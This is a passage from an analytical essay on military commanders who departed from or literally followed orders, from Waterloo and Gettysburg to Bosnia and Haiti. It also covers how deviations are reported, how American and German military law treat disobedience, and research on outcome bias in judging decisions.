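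Perkins later headed the Combined Arms Center, which is responsible for U.S. Army doctrine, when the Army published *Mission Command* in 2012, so the case has had a well-placed advocate. Its most useful lesson may be how carefully he prepared before he asked, which the popular version leaves out.

### Nordbat 2 in Bosnia, 1993–94

The UN sent Nordbat 2, a reinforced Scandinavian battalion, to Bosnia in late 1993 as part of its peacekeeping force. The Strategy Bridge's *Trigger-Happy, Autonomous, and Disobedient* describes a Swedish-commanded unit made up mostly of former Swedish conscripts who had volunteered, with a Danish tank company and a Norwegian helicopter detachment. The battalion had an unclear mandate and very restrictive rules on the use of force.

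The battalion's first commander, Colonel Ulf Henricsson, decided his mission was to protect civilians and that he would disregard rules that might prevent this. When the Swedish government tried to restrain him, he had his radio operator pretend the link was down until the action was complete.

Henricsson was applying what the Swedish army had taught for decades. During the Cold War, Sweden expected an invasion to cut its units off from one another, and even printed warnings in its telephone directories that any announcement of surrender would be false. According to *Trigger-Happy, Autonomous, and Disobedient*, soldiers of every rank learned that hesitation was the only mortal sin. They could disobey orders and break rules "as long as the mission was successful". This made sense for a company isolated behind Soviet lines. In Bosnia, the link to Stockholm worked, so Henricsson had to pretend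 that he was cut off.

He had some reason to fear delay. On 23 October 1993, as the battalion was arriving, Bosnian Croat forces killed more than thirty people in the Muslim village of Stupni Do, then kept UN troops out for three days. The Nordic soldiers who got in could only document what had happened. In such cases troops had a few hours to act usefully, and a battalion that referred every roadblock to headquarters would generally arrive too late.

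The battalion's most famous fight did not involve disobedience. On the night of 29 April 1994, Danish tanks going to relieve a Swedish observation post near Tuzla came under fire from Bosnian Serb forces. The crews fired 72 rounds in reply and lost nobody. UN rules already allowed soldiers to defend themselves, though the Danes did so more forcefully than most UN units.

Henricsson deviated from his own government's orders, and whether this served his commander's purpose depends on whether his commander was the UN or the Swedish government. The UN had sent its force partly to protect civilians, and he could fairly say that he took this more seriously than the officials who wrote the rules. But the Swedish government knew roughly what he was doing and wanted him to stop, so he fails the counterfactual test. He may have been morally right to put threatened civilians first, but in relation to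 his government this was the kind of refusal Milburn defended rather than initiative.

He also relied on his opponents' caution. Militias that controlled a road by threatening unarmed people or lightly armed peacekeepers were reluctant to fight a battalion with tanks, and they often backed down. His approach also put other UN soldiers at risk, because they were scattered across Bosnia in small posts that they could not defend. In May 1995, after NATO aircraft bombed Bosnian Serb ammunition depots, Serb forces took hundreds of UN soldiers hostage elsewhere. When a battalion commander hid his actions from his superiors, they could not warn such posts or weigh the danger to them.

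## Historical cases where deviation or literal obedience did harm

The best-known failures went wrong in four ways. At Spicheren and Gettysburg, officers improved their own position but disrupted plans that other units depended on. At the Marne, nobody was sure who had the authority to decide. At the Mitla Pass, a commander treated a limited permission as covering an action his superiors had refused. On the day of Waterloo, Marshal Grouchy kept following his orders after they no longer helped Napoleon. We can't tell from these cases, or from the famous successes, how often deviation fails.

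### Broken coordination: Spicheren, 1870

In August 1870 three German armies were approaching the French frontier. Moltke wanted the Second Army, the strongest with 194,000 men, to hold the main French force from the front. General Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz's First Army, with about 50,000, would then strike that force in the flank. Moltke wrote in *The Franco-German War of 1870-71* that Steinmetz had orders to gather his army around Tholey, north of the river Saar, and halt there for the time being.

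Steinmetz let his troops spread south onto roads that the Second Army needed, and then had to clear them out of the villages around Ottweiler. The villages to the north were full, so he marched his whole army towards Saarlouis and Saarbrücken. In Sonnenberger's account, this blocked the Second Army's routes, cut off its leading troops from its main body and ruined the plan to encircle the French just inside the border.

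A mistake by a second officer, General Georg von Kameke, started the battle. Kameke commanded one of Steinmetz's divisions and reached Saarbrücken towards noon on 6 August. The French had left the heights behind the town the night before, and German cavalry had reported them in retreat. When French troops on the Spicheren heights fired on two cavalry squadrons, Kameke took them for a rearguard and attacked. They were actually a whole corps under General Charles Frossard, dug in on steep, wooded slopes around a cliff called the Red Hill.

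Kameke began the attack with only one brigade on the field. By four o'clock his division had spread over about three and a half miles, and the French had driven back its left. Other generals marched towards the sound of the guns, some before they had orders, and rescued the attack. But they arrived at different times, and three of them took command one after another. Another division camped about four miles from the fighting because its officers thought the battle was over. The French withdrew after dark.

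Moltke put the losses at 4,871 Prussians and 4,078 French. Sonnenberger cites 6,909 casualties from an earlier account by Moltke, so the number of casualties is uncertain, but the attackers lost more men than the defenders on either count.

Moltke defended the battle on the grounds that "a tactical victory rarely fails to fit in with a strategic design". The battle had stopped Frossard from getting away unharmed and had put the Germans in contact with the main French force. But Moltke was not a neutral witness, as he had told his nephew, who wrote the book's preface, that patriotism forbade damaging the prestige of the army's great men.

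Schlieffen, a later chief of the German general staff, was less satisfied in *Cannae* (1931). He pointed out that the two armies were not due to cross the Saar until 9 August. After the battle they needed at least two days to untangle their troops, so they could not pursue the French while the French were scattered. But he did not blame Steinmetz alone. The Second Army had crowded its corps onto a few roads when other good roads were available, and the two armies together had sent six corps towards Saarbrücken. Schlieffen even credited the junior commanders' initiative with getting both armies out of this jam.

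Schlieffen's book may also make the lost encirclement look more certain than it was in 1870. General von Freytag-Loringhoven, who introduced the book, warned that Schlieffen often attributed his own ideas to earlier commanders, including Moltke. The two lost days may not have delayed the general advance much, since Moltke then held both armies back until the Third Army reached the Saar on 12 August.

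Of the two officers, Steinmetz is harder to defend. Kameke was right to secure the high ground above a river crossing, but wrong to attack a second position without knowing who held it. Steinmetz changed a whole army's place in Moltke's plan, although headquarters was sending him orders by telegraph and he could have asked for other quarters. Moltke responded by keeping the assignment of roads under the king's control. On 11 August he also moved the royal headquarters into the front line, midway between the two armies. Steinmetz still attacked too early at Gravelotte a week later, with heavy losses. Moltke eventually removed him for insubordination, according to Larousse's *Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz*.

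Steinmetz had a clear warning when another army needed the villages where his men were sleeping. Kameke had one when the supposed French rearguard opened heavy fire from a strong position. Moltke conceded that the Germans would have waited for the rest of the division if they had known the French strength.

On the same day, at Wörth, coordination broke down because one general obeyed an order and another did not. The Crown Prince of Prussia, who commanded the Third Army, told his corps to avoid a battle. General Hugo von Kirchbach was already fighting hard across a river and continued on his own responsibility. The Bavarians on his right received the same order and withdrew, just when he needed them to attack the French flank. They later came back and the Germans won, but lost more than 10,000 men. Kirchbach had some reason to continue, since breaking off would have exposed his troops. But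 he should have expected the order to reach his neighbours too, and checked whether they would stay.

### Broken coordination: Gettysburg, 1863

Major General Daniel Sickles was a politician who had no military experience before the American Civil War. On 2 July 1863, the second day of Gettysburg, he commanded the Union army's III Corps. Major General George Meade, who had led the army for only four days, wanted Sickles to hold the southern end of Cemetery Ridge, with his right touching Winfield Hancock's II Corps and his left reaching a hill called Little Round Top. According to Scott Hartwig, writing for HistoryNet, Meade gave this order soon after five in the morning and repeated it at eleven, when Sickles rode to headquarters and said he was unsure of his position.

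Sickles thought his assigned position was too low. Brehm (2026), in *Incremental Decisions on Uneven Ground*, puts it at about 540 feet above sea level and the Peach Orchard, more than half a mile in front of it, at about 578. Two months earlier, at Chancellorsville, Confederate guns had pounded his corps from a hill he had just given up, and he did not want that to happen again.

Sickles had other reasons to worry. The cavalry guarding his front left in the early afternoon, and nobody replaced it. He sent about 300 men to scout the woods beyond the Emmitsburg Road, where they ran into three Alabama regiments. Savas Beatie's *Gettysburg's Peach Orchard* (2019) dates their report of enemy columns moving towards the Union left to about two o'clock. The scouts had not seen the force that was coming to attack Sickles, but he correctly concluded from their report that he would be attacked.

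Sickles then moved his corps to the high ground along the road. Henry Hunt, the army's artillery chief, had advised him not to do this if the enemy held the woods opposite, and the scouts had just confirmed that they did. The new line ran for nearly a mile and a quarter, according to the American Battlefield Trust's *Gettysburg*, and Sickles did not have enough men to hold it. It bent sharply at the Peach Orchard, where Confederate guns could hit it from two sides. Its right end stood about 500 yards in front of Hancock's corps, and nobody was defending Little Round Top. Even Andrew Humphreys, who commanded one of Sickles's two divisions, later testified that he had known nothing of the other division's position or intentions.

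Meade had called his corps commanders to a meeting, and Sickles had asked to be excused because the enemy was in force on his front. Meade insisted that Sickles come, but at about three o'clock he heard that III Corps was out of place and rode out to see for himself. He told Sickles that he had gone beyond the army's support. Meade considered the high ground neutral because neither side could hold it. Sickles offered to go back, but the Confederate guns opened fire almost as they spoke, and Meade judged that it was too late.

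Meade had to send in troops from other corps to save the Union left. Sickles's line collapsed in the evening, and his corps lost about 4,200 of its roughly 10,700 men. Hancock sent in several regiments to stop the Confederates, including the 1st Minnesota, whose casualties the American Battlefield Trust puts at 82 per cent.

Sickles, who lost a leg that day, told a committee of Congress in 1864 that he had taken the line on his own responsibility and that it had saved the army. His claim has some merit, because the Confederates had expected only a few troops at the Peach Orchard and planned to sweep past it into the Union flank. Lafayette McLaws, who was to lead the attack, was astonished at the numbers in front of him, and his superiors had to change the plan on the spot.

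But this benefit does not show that Meade's position would have failed. Porter Alexander, a Confederate artillery commander, reached the Peach Orchard believing that the battle was won. He then saw the main Union ridge, the line Sickles had left, about 1,000 yards further on, with good cover and plenty of places for guns.

Brehm reads the advance more sympathetically, as a series of small steps. Guns went forward for a better view, infantry followed to protect them, and each move seemed sensible on its own. This plausibly explains how the corps got so far out, but it is weaker as a defence. Sickles also directly ordered one of his divisions to change its front after the scouts reported, and a corps commander is responsible for judging how such steps add up.

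The participants' accounts should also be read with care. Sickles later wrote about the battle under the name "Historicus", and Emerging Civil War's *Tardy Daniel Sickles and the First Slow Steps Toward Controversy* (2022) describes how his quarrel with Meade obscured the record. In one of the Historicus articles, he took credit for another independent decision, marching without orders on 1 July to help two hard-pressed corps.

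Sickles could have asked headquarters before he moved on 2 July. He had already ridden there that day, and about an hour passed between the scouts' report and the first Confederate shells. The widening gap on his right was his best warning. Hancock, watching the advance from the ridge, reportedly called it "beautiful to look at" but predicted that the men would not be there long.

### Unclear delegation: the Marne, 1914

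In August 1914 three German armies swung through Belgium to get round the French left. The chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke the younger, stayed in Koblenz and later Luxembourg instead of moving close to the front as his uncle, the elder Moltke, had done. He left the army commanders to coordinate with one another. For a time he put General Karl von Bülow of the Second Army in charge of the other two armies, but on 27 August he made General Alexander von Kluck's First Army independent again.

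Kluck was supposed to pass west of Paris, but by then his army was exhausted and 140 kilometres from its railhead. He turned inwards to strike the flank of the French Fifth Army. This took him east of the city and exposed his own flank to the troops in Paris. The idea was not reckless, as German officers had tried the same move successfully in a 1905 exercise led by Schlieffen. Sonnenberger notes this, and adds that Kluck's chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl, had taken part.

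Kluck's main failure was not coordinating the turn. Moltke's headquarters received no reports from the First or Second Army on 1 or 2 September. On the evening of 2 September, Moltke ordered the Second Army to make the main attack, with the First Army following to guard its flank. But Kluck was already ahead of the Second Army and blocking its path. He did not explain his move until 4 September, when he also demanded that the others keep him better informed. The next day, French troops from the Paris area attacked the corps protecting his right flank.

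Kluck pulled his other corps back to meet them, which opened a gap of roughly 30 miles between his army and Bülow's. British and French troops began to march into it. On 8 September Moltke sent a staff officer, Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, to tour the armies by car, and gave him his instructions orally. Hentsch later maintained that he had authority to order a retreat if he thought it necessary. Others at headquarters remembered that he was only to direct the First Army's retreat towards the gap if it had already begun to withdraw.

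Bülow decided to retreat on the morning of 9 September. Hentsch reached the First Army around midday and spoke to Kuhl, who objected that the army's attack on the French was going well. Hentsch replied that Bülow was pulling back, and invoked the full authority of the high command. Kluck, who had not been present, ordered the withdrawal. The German offensive was over, and within weeks both sides were digging trenches.

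Historians still disagree about who made the decision and whether it was right. According to Sonnenberger, Moltke decided to break off the battle after Hentsch's visit, while in other accounts Hentsch decided on the spot. Some German officers believed for decades that Hentsch had needlessly given up a victory. That seems doubtful, because once Bülow was withdrawing, Kluck would have been alone with enemy forces in front of him and behind him. Moltke had made the greater mistake earlier, when he left three armies that depended on one another for days without anyone clearly in charge.

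Independence did less damage in East Prussia that summer. General Hermann von François disregarded an order to defend further back and attacked the Russians at the border. His army headquarters learned of the attack only when his artillery asked for more ammunition. But only one German army was fighting there, so François had no neighbouring army to disrupt.

Moltke should have taken two days of silence from his most important armies as a sign that they were no longer following a common plan. A week later, Lieutenant Colonel Hentsch, who had no written order, told Kuhl to abandon a battle Kuhl thought he was winning. That was a warning sign for Kuhl, who could at least have asked Hentsch to put his authority in writing.

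### Exceeding a permitted action: the Mitla Pass, 1956

Israel opened the Sinai campaign on 29 October 1956 by dropping 395 paratroopers near the eastern entrance to the Mitla Pass, deep in Egyptian territory. The drop was partly political. Israel had secretly agreed with Britain and France to create a threat to the Suez Canal that would give them a pretext to intervene. For that purpose the paratroopers only had to be near the pass. Colonel Ariel Sharon brought the rest of their brigade overland and joined them on the night of 30 October.

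Sharon wanted to move into the narrow pass, which would be easier to defend than the open, flat ground his men were on. He had heard that Egyptian tanks might attack from the north. The general staff refused. On 31 October a staff officer from Southern Command visited the brigade, and Sharon asked him for permission to send a patrol instead. The officer agreed, on condition that the patrol did not get into a serious fight.

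Major Mordechai Gur led Sharon's patrol of two companies in half-tracks, with three tanks and supporting troops. Egyptian soldiers waiting in caves and trenches on both sides of the road let the column drive in and then trapped it. More paratroopers had to climb the slopes and clear the positions at close range, which took until after nightfall.

The battle killed 38 Israelis and wounded about 120. Estimates of the Egyptian dead range from about 150 to 260. The paratroopers won, then returned to their starting position because the brigade did not need to hold the pass.

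Dayan wrote in his published diary of the campaign that he was angry mainly because the paratroopers had called the operation a patrol to satisfy the general staff, and less because Sharon had fought. He would have preferred them to defy him openly, and he regretted not having built enough trust for that. He also wrote that he took it more seriously when a unit failed to do its task than when it did more than its superiors had asked. This view was consistent with the loose control he practised throughout the campaign, but it may also have encouraged Sharon to expect forgiveness.

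Sharon's supporters argue that the general staff was too far away to judge the danger to the brigade. Sharon may have been right about the ground, but the staff had already refused his request to move. He had cited the possible tank attack in making that request, so it was not a new fact that could justify disregarding the refusal. Guderian had stretched a permission in much the same way in 1940, but the Egyptians at Mitla were well dug in.

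A commander can check whether he is keeping to such a permission by asking whether the officer who gave it would recognise the operation. Gur's two companies with tanks already looked more like an attack than a patrol. The clearest warning was the fire that the first vehicles met at the entrance to the pass. Gur thought the resistance was light and drove on, although his permission did not cover a serious fight and some of his men could still have turned back.

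### Following the letter of an order: Grouchy on the day of Waterloo, 1815

Napoleon defeated the Prussians at Ligny on 16 June 1815 but did not destroy them. The next day he sent Marshal Emmanuel de Grouchy after them with about 33,000 men, while he himself turned against the Duke of Wellington. In a written order, Napoleon told Grouchy to go to Gembloux, follow the Prussians and find out whether they meant to separate from Wellington or join him. The order included no instructions for what to do if they were joining him.

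The Prussians had a long head start and were heading north to Wavre, from where they could march west to Wellington. Grouchy worked out part of this during the night. He wrote to Napoleon that if most of them were going to Wavre, he would follow to keep them away from Wellington. But he did not leave Gembloux until about eight in the morning on 18 June, and he took a road that kept him behind the Prussians rather than between them and Wellington.

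Around noon Grouchy was at Walhain when his officers heard heavy gunfire from the west. General Étienne Gérard, one of his corps commanders, urged him to march towards it. Grouchy refused. Napoleon had told him that he intended to fight Wellington, so the sound was no surprise, and Grouchy's orders were to follow the Prussians.

Grouchy reached Wavre on the afternoon of the Battle of Waterloo and attacked the one Prussian corps still there, about 17,000 men. The other three were already marching to Waterloo. The first of them attacked Napoleon's right at about half past four, and roughly 50,000 Prussians had joined the battle by the time the French army broke. Grouchy won at Wavre the next morning, after Napoleon had already been defeated.

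Grouchy could reasonably have believed that he was doing what Napoleon wanted, although Napoleon blamed him for the defeat at Waterloo and many writers have agreed. Napoleon knew on the morning of the battle that at least some of the Prussians were making for Wavre. An order he sent at about ten o'clock still directed Grouchy there, though it also told him to draw nearer to the main army. A later message called Grouchy to Waterloo, but it reached him in the evening.

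Grouchy might also have arrived too late. The battlefield was about 12 miles from Walhain in a straight line, across a river and along lanes deep in mud, so his leading troops probably could not have got there before evening. Clausewitz, chief of staff of the Prussian corps at Wavre, thought that a general who had his own enemy to deal with had no duty to march towards every cannonade. According to Sonnenberger, the German manual of 1910 similarly held that commanders of smaller units should march to the sound of the guns, while higher commanders should first consider how their decision would affect the overall aim.

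Grouchy's critics reply that he did not need to reach Waterloo. If he had crossed the river Dyle early on 18 June, he could have threatened the Prussian columns on their way west and perhaps delayed some of them. This is the stronger criticism, because Grouchy had himself said the night before that his purpose was to keep the Prussians away from Wellington, yet he kept following them after this no longer served that purpose. By noon he should have suspected the problem, since the Prussians, beaten two days earlier, were moving towards their ally instead of back along their own supply line.

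When the Prussians attacked the Austrian army at Königgrätz in 1866, General Albert von Bonin lost several hours waiting for his superior's orders, even though a letter from royal headquarters allowed him to advance his corps before they arrived. His leading troops reached the battle just in time to help stop the last Austrian counterattack. General Constantin von Alvensleben had just received an order to take up a defensive position, but when a neighbouring division asked for help, he marched, and he arrived in time to relieve the Prussians during the first crisis of the battle. A request for help from a unit in trouble, or permission to start early, strongly suggests that a superior would not want his subordinate to wait.

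The Royal Navy suffered from literal obedience at the Dogger Bank on 24 January 1915. Vice-Admiral David Beatty was chasing a German squadron when shells disabled his flagship. He hoisted signals telling his other ships to steer north-east and attack the enemy's rear. Their commanders read the two signals together as an order to attack the *Blücher*, a damaged German cruiser to the north-east. Four British battlecruisers sank her while the three more valuable German ships escaped.

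Admiral Jacky Fisher, the head of the navy, was furious with Henry Pelly, one of the captains, and wrote that "any fool can obey an order". Michael Symanski, a retired American general writing for the Modern War Institute, puts more of the blame on Admiral John Jellicoe, who commanded the main British fleet and had taught his officers to follow orders strictly. That seems fairer to Pelly, who did what the navy had trained him to do. But the captains could see that the *Blücher* was already crippled and the rest of the German squadron was getting away, so they had good reason to doubt that Beatty wanted all four of them to stop for her.

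## Reporting a deviation and judging it afterwards

An officer who departs from his orders owes his superior a prompt report, because other units will follow the old plan until they hear it has changed. When Kluck turned his army inwards in 1914 without explaining himself, Moltke the younger kept issuing orders for a situation that no longer existed.

### What to report, and when

Both the American and the German rules want the report as early as possible. To adjust the plan, a commander needs to know what has changed, what the subordinate is doing instead, which part of his old task nobody is now doing, and how long he can still turn back. The company commander who leaves his crossroads for an undefended bridge might send this:

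> Bridge at checkpoint 7 is undefended. Leaving the crossroads at 14:20 to seize it. One platoon stays behind. I can turn back until 14:50. Acknowledge.

The neighbouring battalion needs the same message if its supply trucks are due at the crossroads. If the officer's radio is dead, he should send a messenger, keep trying to get through and note the time of each attempt, since investigators may later ask whether he really tried. He needs to report again when he has taken the bridge or failed to.

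Sometimes a soldier deviates from an order because a second superior gives a conflicting one. A German soldier in this position must tell the officer giving the new order about the conflict. If that officer insists, the soldier obeys him and tells the first superior as soon as possible.

### What the superior can do

A brigade commander who hears that the company is moving to the bridge has four choices, and he can combine some of them:

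- **Adopt the change.** He makes the bridge the company's new task and tells the other units. From then on the company is following orders again.
- **Adjust other units.** He sends the supply trucks by another road or moves his reserve to the crossroads.
- **Limit it.** He lets the company take the bridge but forbids it to cross.
- **Reverse it.** He orders the company back.

A deviation becomes harder to reverse as time passes. By the time Meade reached Sickles at Gettysburg, it was too late to pull him back. A commander in that position has to compare going on with going back, and the original plan may no longer be available.

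The superior commander should also leave the question of blame until later. He might know friendly artillery is about to shell the bridge and recall a company that acted sensibly, or he might support a reckless move because it has gone too far to stop.

### American law

An officer who departs from an order might commit one of two main offences under American military law. The first is wilful disobedience of a superior commissioned officer, under Article 90 of the military code. The United States Code's *Art. 90. Willfully disobeying superior commissioned officer* (2024) allows a court-martial to impose the death penalty in wartime and any lesser punishment at other times. Lawfare, a legal website, explains that the superior must have given the order to that subordinate in particular.

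Article 92 is broader and also covers dereliction of duty. For an ordinary order, according to *Article 92* (2015), prosecutors must prove that a member of the armed forces issued it, and that the accused knew of it, had a duty to obey it and failed to do so. An older version of the text, *MCM Article 92*, applies the dereliction charge to someone who knew, or should have known, of his duties and failed in them wilfully, through neglect or through "culpable inefficiency".

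A court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate disobeys it at his own risk. The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Lawfare notes that the code does not make obeying an unlawful order a separate offence, though a soldier who carries out a criminal order can be guilty of the crime itself.

None of this helps the officer on Hill 101 much. His order is perfectly lawful, and events have only made it useless.

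### German law

The German army teaches recruits to sort orders by whether they are binding. An unlawful order can still be binding, as the Bundeswehr's *Befehl und Gehorsam*, a training text, sets out:

| Order | What the soldier does |
|---|---|
| Lawful | Must obey |
| Breaks a service regulation, commits a minor breach of international law, or breaks another law without being a crime | Must obey |
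| Has no service purpose, violates human dignity or demands something unreasonable | May refuse |
| Would be a crime or a serious breach of international law | Must refuse |

The text's motto for doubtful orders is "First obey, then complain!" In its example, a leader orders his driver through a red light. The driver must obey because this is normally a minor traffic offence, but the order no longer binds him if he is likely to kill someone. *Strenger Verweis wegen Einfahrens in einen für den Verkehr gesperrten Bereich* (2022), a German ruling on military discipline by the 2. Wehrdienstsenat, held that a soldier who obeys a binding order bears no guilt for the breaches of duty it involves.

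Simple disobedience is a crime in Germany only if the soldier causes a serious consequence, intentionally or through negligence, such as danger to someone's life or to the troops' fighting power. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Without such a consequence, it is only a disciplinary offence. Two officers who make the same decision may therefore face different charges if only one of the decisions turns out badly.

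Refusing an order is a separate crime, even if nothing bad results. A soldier commits it if he openly rebels against an order or keeps disobeying after his superior has repeated it. The superior's answer to a report therefore matters legally. An officer who has left his post and is then told to go back is in much greater legal danger if he carries on.

### Is serving the intent a defence?

Neither the American rules on defences nor the German training text lists serving the commander's intent as a defence, so an officer would have to make that argument indirectly.

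In the United States, an officer charged with disobedience could argue that he had no duty to follow an order that no longer fit the situation, because Army doctrine required him to depart from it. He could add that he did not disobey wilfully if he announced his move and offered to turn back, since the manual for courts-martial describes wilful disobedience as an intentional defiance of authority. These arguments seem reasonable, but a court might not accept that doctrine can cancel a direct order, because doctrine is guidance and not a statute.

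The German text offers an officer somewhat more support. It describes command and obedience as the principle by which soldiers carry out a superior's intent, and says that the army applies this principle partly through Auftragstaktik. But its list of non-binding orders doesn't include orders overtaken by events.

Austria comes closest to writing the idea into its rules. Under *§ 7 ADV Gehorsam*, in the army's general service regulations (Allgemeine Dienstvorschriften für das Bundesheer), a soldier does not fulfil his duty merely by following an order literally without regard to its evident intent, so an officer who stayed on an empty Hill 101 would have failed to obey.

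In practice, an officer's best protection is a superior who approves of what he did, since commanders largely decide whether a case goes to trial.

### Captain Rockwood in Haiti, 1994

Captain Lawrence Rockwood reached Haiti on 23 September 1994, four days after American troops began landing under an agreement with the country's military rulers. The rulers were to stay until the elected president returned in October, and they still ran the prisons. Rockwood's job as a counterintelligence officer was to analyse threats to the American force. But he had heard President Bill Clinton say on television that one aim of the operation was "to stop the brutal atrocities", and he believed that political prisoners were dying in the National Penitentiary in Port-au-Prince.

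Rockwood spent a week trying to get someone to inspect the prison. *Acting on Conscience*, Wrage's case study for the U.S. Naval Academy, reports that he went to the lawyers, the chaplain and the civil affairs staff, who said that the force had no jurisdiction over prisons. The military police refused him an escort. His superior, Lieutenant Colonel Frank Bragg, told him to concentrate on protecting American troops. On 28 September Rockwood read that soldiers in another town had found more than 30 starving men in a cell no larger than 15 feet square.

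The next day a grenade attack killed several supporters of the elected president, and the American commander, Major General David Meade, put more effort into finding the attackers. Rockwood complained to the Inspector General, the officer who handles grievances, and named eight officers in his chain of command. He learned that Meade would not see the complaint for at least a week.

On the evening of 30 September Rockwood climbed over the compound wall. He hitched a ride to the prison with a Haitian, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dismissal of Army Captain Raises U.S. Policy Questions* (1995). Carrying a loaded rifle, he demanded a list of the prisoners. He stayed for about three hours, until an American officer from the embassy persuaded him to unload the rifle and leave. He had seen crowded cells and emaciated men, but no torture. The next day he walked out of the hospital where doctors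 were evaluating him and went to tell Bragg what he had seen. When Bragg ordered him to be quiet, Rockwood shouted at him.

The Army offered Rockwood a lesser, non-judicial punishment and the chance to resign. He refused, and a court-martial tried him in May 1995. According to The Virginian-Pilot's *Army Kicks Out Captain Who Inspected Haitian Penitentiary, but Skips Prison* (1995), the five officers on the panel could have imprisoned him for six years and three months, but they only dismissed him from the Army and took away his pay.

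The panel acquitted him of both charges under Article 92, which alleged failure to obey orders and dereliction. It convicted him of conduct unbecoming an officer for the way he left the compound and demanded entry to the prison, but the general who reviewed the verdict threw that conviction out. The convictions that stood were for missing his evening shift, leaving the hospital, being disrespectful to Bragg and disobeying him by refusing to stop talking. People often misremember the case as a conviction for inspecting a prison.

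In *United States v. Rockwood* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces upheld these convictions. The judges held that a commander, not his subordinate, decides how to weigh the safety of his troops against the protection of civilians. They found no legal duty that could justify Rockwood leaving his post. The trial judge had also let the panel consider whether Rockwood had good reason to fear that prisoners would immediately die or suffer serious harm unless he acted. The appeal judges thought the panel could rationally find that he did not, because he had no current information about the penitentiary. He had inferred its condition from other prisons, a general report and Haiti's history.

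They allowed that a court might consider such a defence from another officer if the duty was mundane and the threat to civilians was clearly defined and immediate. They also declined to decide whether an officer could ever excuse leaving his post by citing a more important task.

Rockwood's appeal to the President's intent fails because it relied on only one of Clinton's several aims in Haiti. On 19 September, at a news conference Rockwood did not recall seeing, Clinton called the safety of the troops his first and most important concern. Rockwood ranked his chosen aim above the others, against the decision of the commander responsible for ranking them. Cohn and colleagues reject this kind of step from task to policy.

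The best argument for the captain is that he had asked almost everyone and could not wait a week if prisoners were dying every night. But one captain at the prison could not protect anyone after he left. The next morning, the commander of the American military police in the area visited the same prison on other business and got a full tour. He called the conditions terrible, though not immediately life-threatening, and recommended relief for the prisoners that day.

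### General von Sponeck at Kerch, 1941

In December 1941 Lieutenant General Hans von Sponeck was holding the Kerch peninsula, at the eastern end of the Crimea, to guard the rear of General Erich von Manstein's Eleventh Army while it besieged Sevastopol. Soviet troops landed around Kerch on 26 December. Sponeck asked that day and again on 28 December to pull his one division back to the neck of the peninsula, where it would have a shorter line to defend. Manstein refused both times, and the division contained the landings.

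On 29 December the Soviets landed four more divisions at Feodosia, behind Sponeck, where the Germans had little more than a battalion of engineers. The landing force could now cut off his division and threaten the rear of the whole army. Sponeck ordered the withdrawal and informed Manstein. Manstein ordered him to halt, but the message never reached Sponeck's command post.

Manstein later claimed that Sponeck had broken the radio link on purpose to avoid another refusal. Eberhard Einbeck, Sponeck's operations officer, blamed the weather, a telephone exchange lost at Feodosia and a shortage of radios for a headquarters moving about 100 kilometres. Sonnenberger finds these explanations reasonable. But neither witness was neutral, since Manstein had dismissed Sponeck and Einbeck had helped make the decision.

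Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, presided over Sponeck's court-martial. Before the hearing, he told one of the judges what the sentence would be and that Sponeck would be pardoned, but not the facts of the case. The court convicted Sponeck of "negligent disobedience in the field", according to Stadt Germersheim, the town where he was later imprisoned, and sentenced him to death. Hitler reduced this to six years' detention. In 1944, after other officers tried to kill Hitler, Heinrich Himmler had Sponeck executed, although he had been in prison throughout the plot.

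The trial is weak evidence of whether Sponeck decided well. Hitler had banned all retreats on 16 December, and Sonnenberger concludes that the court made an example of Sponeck to enforce the ban, even though it had not reached Sponeck's headquarters. Other generals who defied or challenged the ban that winter, including Guderian, lost their commands but were not executed for it.

Sponeck has a good case on the three questions his lawyer put to the court. Manstein had refused permission to withdraw when the landings were all in front of the division, and the landing at Feodosia changed that. It is harder to say whether Sponeck could assume that withdrawal fitted Manstein's plan, because Manstein thought his army could not cope with the loss of the peninsula. But if the division had stayed, Manstein would probably have lost it as well as the peninsula. Manstein wrote after the war that he had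 not dismissed Sponeck for acting on his own authority, and that he had often done so himself.

Sponeck is not a moral example. The historian Erik Grimmer-Solem, in *»Selbständiges verantwortliches Handeln«*, shows that Sponeck and his units took an active part in the campaign against "Jewish Bolshevism" in Ukraine in 1941, and so helped the Nazi regime carry out ethnic cleansing. The German air force had named a base after him, and WW2 Gravestone's *Sponeck, Hans Emil Otto Graf von* records that it renamed the base in 2015, after the study appeared. The withdrawal does not excuse his crimes, and they have no bearing on whether it was a sound military decision.

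### Judging a decision by its result

In May 1940 Erwin Rommel's superiors ordered his division to secure its bridgehead over the Meuse. He instead drove deep into the French rear and lost contact with his superiors. Sonnenberger cites the view that Rommel's success justified his decision. Sponeck had at least as good a case for departing from his orders, judging by what each man knew at the time, and he reported what he was doing.

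Outcome bias is psychologists' term for the habit of judging a decision by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested for it in five experiments with students, reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one case, a physician decided on a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and probably lengthen his life, but killed 8 per cent of patients. The students had the same information as the physician, yet they rated decisions like this one as better when the patient lived than when he died. With money gambles, they also thought better of a choice if the rejected option would have turned out badly. The students who were asked said that results should not count, but results still influenced their judgements.

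Professionals show the same bias as students judging imaginary doctors. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. Some reviewers read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent, but the cases were otherwise identical. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points. Raanan Lipshitz found a similar effect in judgements of military decisions in *Either a Medal or a Corporal* (1989). Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated Baron and Hershey's first experiment with 692 people online and found the bias again.

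It isn't always a mistake to learn from a result. Suppose half of the officers who deviate have thought carefully and succeed 70 per cent of the time, while the other half are careless and succeed 40 per cent of the time. If all an inquiry knows is that an officer failed, the chance that he was careful drops from 50 per cent to

0.5 × 0.3 ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 33 per cent.

If he succeeded, it rises to about 64 per cent. But the result is useful evidence of his care only while the inquiry doesn't know how he decided. Once the inquiry has his messages, map and reasons, it can judge his care directly, and the result should add almost nothing. The students and anaesthetists were wrong to give weight to the result when they already had the facts.

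Bringing in outside judges may not prevent outcome bias. In an experiment by Brownback and Kuhn (2019), reported in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, people could see exactly how much effort someone had made and still punished him for bad luck. Judges with no stake in the result were just as biased. People given the option of not learning about the luck did not use it.

### Questions for a fair inquiry

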